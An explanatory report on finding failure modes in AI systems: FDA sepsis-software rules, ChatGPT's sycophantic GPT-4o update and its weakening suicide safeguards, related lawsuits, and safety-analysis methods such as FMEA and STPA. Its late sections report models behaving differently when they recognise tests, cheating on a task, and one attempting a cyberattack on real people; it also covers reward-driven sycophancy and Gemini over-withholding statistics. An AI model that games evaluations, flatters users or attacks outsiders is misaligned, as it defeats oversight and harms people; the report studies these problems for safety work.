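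FDA relaxed its interpretation of these rules in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it will generally not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. FDA also deleted a line that had excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that urgent alerts can still count as devices, contrary to some readers' interpretation of the deletion, because several of FDA's own examples still treat time-critical software as a device. CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance, includes sepsis alerts among the time-critical software that still counts as a device.

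If a sepsis alert is a device, its maker has to do much of the work of finding its failures. In January 2025 the FDA proposed guidance recommending that makers of AI devices describe their training data, report how performance varies between patient groups, and plan how to monitor performance after release. A maker can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how they will be tested. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could cover retraining at individual hospitals, and the maker would have to decide in advance what result would rule out an update.

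For exempt software, the law relies heavily on clinicians being able to review each recommendation. A doctor who sees that an alert came from a fast heart rate and a high temperature may correctly dismiss it. But the most serious failure in the 2021 study was that no alert appeared for two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a doctor cannot review a recommendation that the software never made. Someone can find that failure only by comparing the scores with the outcomes of many patients, and the exemption does not require the developer to make that comparison.

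## ChatGPT and users in distress

Hospitals bought Epic's sepsis model for a medical purpose, so everyone involved knew that its errors could harm patients. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost any use, such as homework, coding or holiday planning, but some users tell it that they want to die. Although ChatGPT isn't sold as a safety-critical system, it is one, because a bad answer to these users can contribute to a death.

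To find this kind of hazard, a developer has to learn how people actually use its product, not just consider what the product is for. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use "wasn't a primary focus" for the company at the time.

### Rare failures among 800 million users

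In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*. That works out to

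0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

A further estimate of 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though some people belong to both groups.

If ChatGPT responded well to 99 percent of the 1.2 million, it would still respond badly to 12,000 people every week. A human counsellor with the same failure rate who saw 20 suicidal clients a week would handle a session badly about once every five weeks. The risk to each person is the same, but a single company's software produces all 12,000 bad responses, and one change to it might prevent most of them.

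OpenAI warns that the 0.15 percent figure is uncertain, because small measurement errors can greatly distort estimates of rare events. If its detection system wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of users, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The system will also miss people who only hint at their plans. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, 120,000 people a week would be discussing suicidal plans with ChatGPT.

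### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users by agreeing with or flattering them, even when this is dishonest or bad for them. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

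In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account of the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, engineers score the replies using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

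Invented numbers can illustrate how a change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The preference switches once the ratings count for more than 37.5 percent, so several small changes that each seem harmless could together push the model past that point. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that the changes had looked beneficial individually. Waymo's new predictions may also have looked beneficial before they interacted with an old rule about blocking buses.

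OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so it could miss much the same problems as the training had.

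Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease.

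The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear from early use, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It committed to blocking a launch if a model has behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. The first rule addresses the decision that went wrong in April, although someone still has to decide when a tester's unease is serious enough to stop a release.

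Monitoring caught the behaviour quickly because it was common and easy to notice. Two days of user feedback would be much less likely to reveal a failure that happens only after weeks of private conversation with one person.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with sympathy. If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should direct them to professional help, such as a crisis line. Separate classifiers, programs that sort messages by type, check the replies and block those that break the rules.

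OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, that these safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a person first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It also said that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked.

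A long conversation would be riskier even without any degradation, because it gives the model more chances to fail. If each reply goes badly wrong with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 1,000, a single reply is almost always safe, but a conversation of 500 replies has about a 39 percent chance of containing a bad one. With degradation, *p* also rises as the conversation goes on. OpenAI did not explain why degradation happens. One plausible reason is that the model bases each reply on everything said so far, so hundreds of intimate messages can shift its behavior away from what it learned in training.

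On the day of OpenAI's statement, a medical journal published an independent study in which RAND researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers concluded that all three needed "further refinement" (Fortune, 2025). The chatbots regularly refused to answer the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less direct ones, some of which ChatGPT answered when it should have treated them as warning signs. Gemini sometimes withheld even basic statistics, which is also a failure if someone needs them to help a friend. The study did not test extended conversations, where OpenAI had just described a weakness, so its fairly reassuring result on the most dangerous questions may not apply to them.

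### What OpenAI's later tests measured

In September OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

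OpenAI then compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type and used software to grade the answers. Clinicians separately compared the October version with GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable answers, August | Acceptable answers, October | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
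| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave at least 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o had. On a harder test that OpenAI introduced in October, the same GPT-5 model handled barely a quarter of the conversations about psychosis and mania acceptably. Without a hard enough test, a developer can improve on its previous model and still not know how badly the new one performs.

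OpenAI tested the model on conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9 percent of answers about suicide that were still bad can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users get bad answers. If engineers picked some of these conversations because the August model had failed on them, the improvement would also look larger than it was. The clinicians' comparison is less favorable and probably more informative, though the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of answers.

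OpenAI also estimated that bad responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65 percent in ordinary use. It did not publish the rate before or after, so outsiders can't estimate how many people still receive a dangerous answer. A 65 percent reduction would leave about 12,600 failures a week if ChatGPT had been failing 3 percent of the 1.2 million people, but about 1,260 if it had been failing 0.3 percent.

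OpenAI reported "over 95% reliability" in long conversations on a new set of difficult cases based on real situations. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether this means 95 percent of conversations or of replies. If it means conversations, one in 20 of these hard cases goes wrong. If it means replies, and failures are independent, fewer than one in ten 50-reply conversations would be free of bad answers.

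In February 2026 OpenAI said it had new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives no results from them. OpenAI has since replaced the models in the 2025 tests, so neither its October scores nor RAND's findings describe the models people use in late 2026. What those tests measured still matters, because a newer model could pass every single-question test and still have the same weakness in long conversations.

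### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Raine had been using GPT-4o, but its sycophantic update was released two weeks after he died, so the update can't have contributed to his death.

The family alleges that Raine told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024, and that over the following months it gave him harmful information and helped him hide the signs of an earlier attempt. It sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Fortune reported that, according to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. The parents also argue that OpenAI could have stopped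 these conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). No court has yet tested these claims at trial.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 response, it said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed any harm partly on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm.

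OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Without them, nobody outside the case can judge how the harmful replies compare with the helpful ones. But the two sides' numbers are compatible, because a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI itself described the failure in long conversations in a similar way.

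Raine's history matters to causation, because a jury would have to decide whether he would have died without ChatGPT. But it does little to rebut the claim that the safeguards were inadequate, because they are meant to protect people already at risk, many of whom will have been at risk for years.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. A negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care, so plaintiffs benefit greatly if a court treats a chatbot as a product. But judges have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) finds it unclear whether strict liability applies.

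The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbot characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of his long and intimate conversations with the app's characters. According to George Mason University (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred such claims, as it had in lawsuits over music, films and video games.

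In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, including the strict-liability claims, and later refused to let the company appeal immediately (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision does not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

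A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its expression. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. A reply that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts is expression, but the developer's training affected how likely the model was to write it. The weakening of safeguards in long conversations could count as a design defect even though it appears only in what the model writes.

Garcia's case will not resolve this because the parties settled. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

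In February 2026, a California court combined twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused challenges to the complaints, which delayed any decision on whether ChatGPT is a product. In August, the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither order decided whether OpenAI was at fault.

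In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the California proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. The complaint alleges that he had no history of mental illness. If that is correct, OpenAI can't rely on earlier risk factors the way it has in the Raine case.

In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge let another case, over a murder-suicide, proceed alongside a similar one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing Altman of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports that Google faces a lawsuit alleging that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

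### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen this use

Developers can reasonably argue that they aren't responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose tool. Users can ask ChatGPT about anything, and it usually can't verify who they are or what they intend. OpenAI has made a version of this argument in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of this defense depends on what he told ChatGPT, because OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects a user planning to hurt others.

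The argument that the harm was unforeseeable is much weaker for suicide. OpenAI had trained its models to handle the subject since early 2023, tested their answers about it before releases, and run classifiers to detect it. Its terms of use also prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide, and a company that prohibits a misuse has usually expected it, as with Tesla's drivers.

It is less clear when OpenAI knew that the safeguards weakened over long conversations. In its August statement, the company said only that it had "learned over time". Internal records may eventually show when, but OpenAI could have looked for the problem without waiting for a death. Testers can write a long conversation in advance, or have a second model play a distressed user for several hundred messages, and check whether the replies get worse. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced results from tests of long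 conversations.

### What a developer can do with a warning sign

A company that detects distress must still decide how to respond. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else (both rates are invented). It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 4 million by mistake, so only about one flag in five would be right. Calling the police for every flag would send officers to many people who were in no danger. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

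But refusing to give dangerous information or moving a conversation to a more careful model does little harm when a flag is wrong. The evidence also gets stronger as flags accumulate, since one flagged message may be a quotation from a novel, but 377 in one teenager's account over several months are very unlikely to all be mistakes. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was still researching how to keep its safeguards reliable across separate conversations. If the complaint's count is right, the company had the information it needed to respond more firmly to Raine, just as Tesla had with the driver who kept losing access to Autopilot.

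The family's comparison with copyright is less persuasive. Someone who can't get a song's lyrics loses very little, but a chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide may cut them off from the only place they have talked about it.

Some people seem to benefit from talking to chatbots. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a therapy chatbot for four weeks or waited for access to it. Symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average among participants with depression who used it. But the researchers had built that chatbot for therapy and supervised its conversations, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. An earlier survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, a companion app, better reflects ordinary use. Thirty of them said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. But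 the survey had no comparison group, and people who had been harmed or had given up on the app were less likely to be in it.

These benefits are a reason to keep chatbots available to people in distress, and they make the quality of the answers more important. They don't justify leaving out safeguards that would preserve them. Since September 2025 OpenAI has offered parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager may be in trouble, and in February 2026 it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Both can bring in someone who knows the user, without involving the police. Neither helps a teenager whose parents haven't set up the controls or an adult who has nobody to name, so the model's own replies remain the main safeguard for them.

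## Searching for failure modes before release

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the April 2025 update, but nobody had created a test for it. Safety engineers have several methods for turning such concerns into tests. Suppose, for example, that a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot that tells customers how much of a medicine to take. A language model reads the question and picks out the medicine, the patient's age and weight, and any other medicines the patient takes. An ordinary calculator works out the dose from a table that pharmacists have checked, and the model writes the reply. The chatbot can also hand the customer over to a pharmacist.

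Studies of similar systems suggest where to look for failures. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (2025) describes a chatbot that never gave a wrong result when simulated clinicians wrote out their requests in full. It occasionally gave wrong results when they used medical shorthand, because the model entered the wrong values into a calculator that worked correctly. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) classified 178 failures in 148 patients' reviews by what went wrong and, separately, by why. A clinician then rated the harm each failure would probably cause if nobody checked the advice, on a scale from none to death.

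### Scoring failures one by one

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team examines how each step of a process could go wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes a health-care version in which people from several disciplines draw a flowchart and list the possible failures with their causes and effects. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect in advance. They then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and work on the failures with the highest numbers first.

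For the pharmacy chatbot, a team might produce these scores:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ask about other medicines | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Sends customers to a pharmacist needlessly | 2 | 9 | 5 | 90 |
| Reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

The team would then deal with needless referrals before an error that gives a child 2.2 times the correct dose.

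*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls this way of ranking failures "seriously flawed". The scores put failures in order but don't measure how far apart they are, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a 4. Multiplying the scores is therefore invalid, as Quality Digest explains. If the team relabelled 9 as 12 on its severity scale, the overdose would score 96 and rank above the needless referrals, even though the team's judgment of both failures had not changed.

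According to Sensemore, a handbook from the American and German car industries has engineers look up the three scores together in a table instead of multiplying them, so that low scores elsewhere can't cancel out a high severity. This fixes the ranking but doesn't make the scores more accurate. Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a brake hose leaks, but a new language model has no such history, and its error rate may change with the next update.

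### Looking for unsafe instructions

FMEA works best when one part fails at a time. It could easily miss a crash like Uber's, where several parts did what their designers intended but the combination was deadly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from how the whole system is controlled. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that analysts map the controllers, sensors, people and surroundings, look for unsafe control actions, and work out constraints that would prevent them. A control action is any instruction that changes what happens next, such as telling a customer to take two tablets.

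STPA divides unsafe control actions into four types:

| Type | Example for the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|
| Not giving an instruction that is needed | A parent describes an overdose, and the chatbot does not tell them to get emergency help |
| Giving an instruction that is unsafe | It recommends a painkiller to someone already taking the same ingredient in a cold remedy |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It states a dose before asking for the child's weight, and the parent closes the chat |
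| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | It keeps sending reminders to take a medicine after the course has ended |

For each example, analysts ask how it could happen. The chatbot might state the dose too early because its developers rewarded short conversations. The corresponding constraint requires the calculator to refuse to produce a child's dose until the customer has confirmed the weight and its unit.

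The map also includes people. If managers cut the number of pharmacists on duty, a customer referred to one may wait 40 minutes, give up and guess. FMEA could miss this because no component has failed, but in STPA the late answer is an unsafe control action.

### Known and unknown hazards

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate a hazard by the severity of the possible injury, how often the situation arises, and how easily people can control it. A table converts these ratings into a safety level from A, the lowest, to D, and hazards that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

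Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how this can hide a danger. In their example, a driver-assistance system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go where they need to steer. The analysis under ISO 26262 assigned this hazard to ordinary quality management because the driver remains responsible for the car. But ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, required a further assessment of the remaining risk because the injuries could be severe. The ISO 26262 rating depends on the driver catching the mistake, which Tesla's drivers often failed to do.

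ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the pharmacy, an adult asking about a standard dose of ibuprofen is known and not hazardous. A parent who gives a weight without a unit is known and hazardous, so the team must change the design or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable. Some unknown scenarios are harmless, but the hazardous ones are the hardest to deal with, and the standard directs developers to search for them.

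A team can estimate how often customers will run into hazards it hasn't identified. If pharmacists review 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions and find no new kind of hazard, the formula used for robotaxi mileage gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one question in 1,000 would reveal one. The estimate holds only while customers keep asking similar questions.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. It defines an AI model partly as something that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge", which separates learned components from software that only follows written rules. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle. The standard also requires them to trace safety requirements from the vehicle down to the model,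 but gives no specific method for doing so. None of the three standards applies to a pharmacy, but a pharmacy's engineers could still borrow the ideas.

### Scenario tests and adversarial tests

Testers then turn the hazards into concrete cases. With 500 medicines, 6 age groups, 10 health conditions and 20 ways of wording a question, there are 600,000 combinations. Rather than test them all, testers can choose cases so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. This takes as few as 10,000 cases, the number of ways to pair a medicine with a wording. Testers would find that the chatbot misreads the shorthand for one medicine, but might miss an error that occurs only for an elderly patient with kidney disease whose carer uses shorthand.

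Adversarial testers search for the worst case by repeatedly rewording a question, building on whatever brings the chatbot closer to a dangerous answer. A second model can do the same by playing a hurried parent who keeps changing the details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test of this kind, with simulated adversarial users in conversations about mental health. Like OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, an adversarial search can't measure how often customers will get a dangerous answer. To estimate that, the pharmacy needs a random sample of real questions, perhaps from its telephone line.

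Both kinds of test also depend on what the graders accept. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tested how well three language models judged the urgency of cases in Nigerian primary care. All three scored 100 percent on a lenient measure of safety for cases that needed immediate referral, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 23 percent on a strict measure because it tended to rate emergencies as less urgent than they were. The model with the highest overall accuracy also had the most kinds of failure, so a pharmacy that releases whichever model scores highest could choose badly.

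### Detecting unfamiliar questions

No set of tests covers everything, so engineers can add a detector that compares each new input with the training data while the system is running. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, use a method called SafeML in a simulated line of automated cars that follow a human driver and read traffic signs. It works as follows:

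1. For each of the image's three colour channels, the software measures the Wasserstein distance between the new image and the training images. This is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution of values into the other, counting how much has to move and how far.
2. It draws many random samples for comparison and measures their distances from the training images in the same way. The share of samples at least as far away as the new image is the channel's *p*-value.
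3. If the smallest of the three *p*-values is 0.01 or less, the software flags the image as unfamiliar.
4. The car then stops relying on the sign and falls back to a simpler form of cruise control.

The threshold largely determines the rate of false alarms. If the *p*-values are accurate, each channel wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar images, so the three together flag between 1 and 3 percent. A car that read 1,000 ordinary signs would fall back needlessly 10 to 30 times. The threshold does not determine what share of unfamiliar images the detector misses, so engineers have to measure that with unfamiliar images of their own. The result may not hold for the ones the car later encounters.

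A pharmacy could apply the same idea to numerical representations of its customers' questions and pass the questions with unusual representations to a pharmacist. How much this helps depends on why the model would get a question wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three cases for a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for. A rare European sign falls within those conditions but appears in few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough examples.

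The pharmacy's equivalents are a question about a dog's medicine, a question about a rarely prescribed drug, and a question about a common drug that the model gets wrong anyway. A detector that measures distance from the training data will probably flag the first, might flag the second, and will almost certainly miss the third. It would also miss a change in the correct answer, such as when regulators lower a drug's maximum dose, because customers will keep asking about the drug in the same words.

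### Staged release and regression testing

In a staged release, a company first offers a new version to a small share of users. Suppose the pharmacy answers 100,000 questions a day, an update makes one answer in 10,000 dangerous, and staff need two days to notice and withdraw it. A full release would produce about 20 dangerous answers, while a release to 5 percent of customers would produce about one.

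However, a small first stage may reveal nothing. The smaller group would have a 37 percent chance of getting no dangerous answers over those two days. For a 95 percent chance of at least one, the stage would have to last six days, and someone would still have to recognise the answer as dangerous. A safer first stage would have pharmacists check the chatbot's draft answers before customers see them, much as some hospitals recorded sepsis scores without showing them to staff.

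Regression testing means rerunning old tests after every update and adding a new one for each failure found. It is good at catching old faults that return, but it would catch a new fault, such as the one that made Waymo's cars pass school buses, only if someone had already written a test for that situation.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so running each test once is not enough. If an update causes the chatbot to get a question wrong one time in ten when it used to always get it right, a single run will miss the change nine times out of ten. The pharmacy would need to run the test 29 times to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

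OpenAI also simulates deployment, a method it lists in *How we measure alignment* (2026) alongside fixed tests for known risks, monitoring and adversarial audits. For GPT-6 Astra, it used internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour. A pharmacy could do something similar by running an updated chatbot on last month's questions and having pharmacists review every answer in which the dose changed.

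### Right once and wrong the next time

The strongest models still make mistakes on easy questions, and an ordinary test can hide how unreliable they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants.

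The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and got every family of questions right at least once. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 percent. So in about one family in seven, a model that could answer correctly still got something wrong.

The pharmacy's customers will word the same question in many ways, so a single-try score of 97 percent is poor grounds for release. For questions where an error could kill, the pharmacy should require the right answer on every try and in every wording, and have a pharmacist handle questions about any medicine that fails this test. It could also have the chatbot answer each question several times and refer the customer to a pharmacist if the doses differ. That would catch an occasional mistake, but not one the model makes every time.

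Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the exam is harder for models than everyday use, and the 86 percent does not estimate how such a chatbot would perform. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a chatbot that reads typed questions may do better, and one that reads photographs of medicine labels may do worse.

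### Tests that a model may recognise

A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

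A model may consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior, and the evidence on whether models do change it is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was not.

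A small experiment suggests that some newer models behave differently when told they are being tested. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs of one task, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

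A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for a release decision than it used to be, especially about conduct a model could change at will, such as following a rule against giving certain advice. The problem is smaller for plain errors, since a model that misreads shorthand will probably do so whether or not it recognises a test. The pharmacy can reduce the problem by testing with real customers' questions, including their typing mistakes, and then checking whether the chatbot behaves the same way in the first stage of release.

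### Whether interpretability can explain a failure

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Nolte and colleagues wrote in 2025 that humans need indirect methods to comprehend models with up to trillions of interacting parameters.

Researchers can now partly explain a model's behaviour. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of transcripts, the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A pharmacy investigating an overdose would need a more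 complete explanation that could predict which other questions will produce the same error.

A model's account of its own behaviour can suggest a cause for a failure, but developers still need to investigate to establish it. During a test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but justified this with invalid arguments. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

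For now, the most practical way to explain a failure is to change one thing in the input at a time. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a child weighing "44 lb" but the right dose for one weighing "44 pounds", engineers have found the trigger without looking inside the network. They can then test other abbreviations and make the chatbot confirm the unit.

### Failures nobody imagined

All these methods seem limited to finding failures that the analysts can imagine. Even when a computer generates the questions, someone has to decide in advance what counts as a bad answer.

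A systematic method relies less on analysts' imagination. For Cruise's robotaxi, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would have required analysts to ask when an instruction to pull over could be unsafe, even if they had not foreseen the hit-and-run. Real customers' questions and automated searches also produce cases that no analyst would have thought of.

A company can estimate how many failure modes it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 30 and the second finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the failure modes, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. The teams found 36 between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

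This works only if the teams think independently. Two groups of engineers with the same training will tend to find the same failures and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. A second team of nurses and parents would be a better check, though they might share some of the engineers' assumptions.

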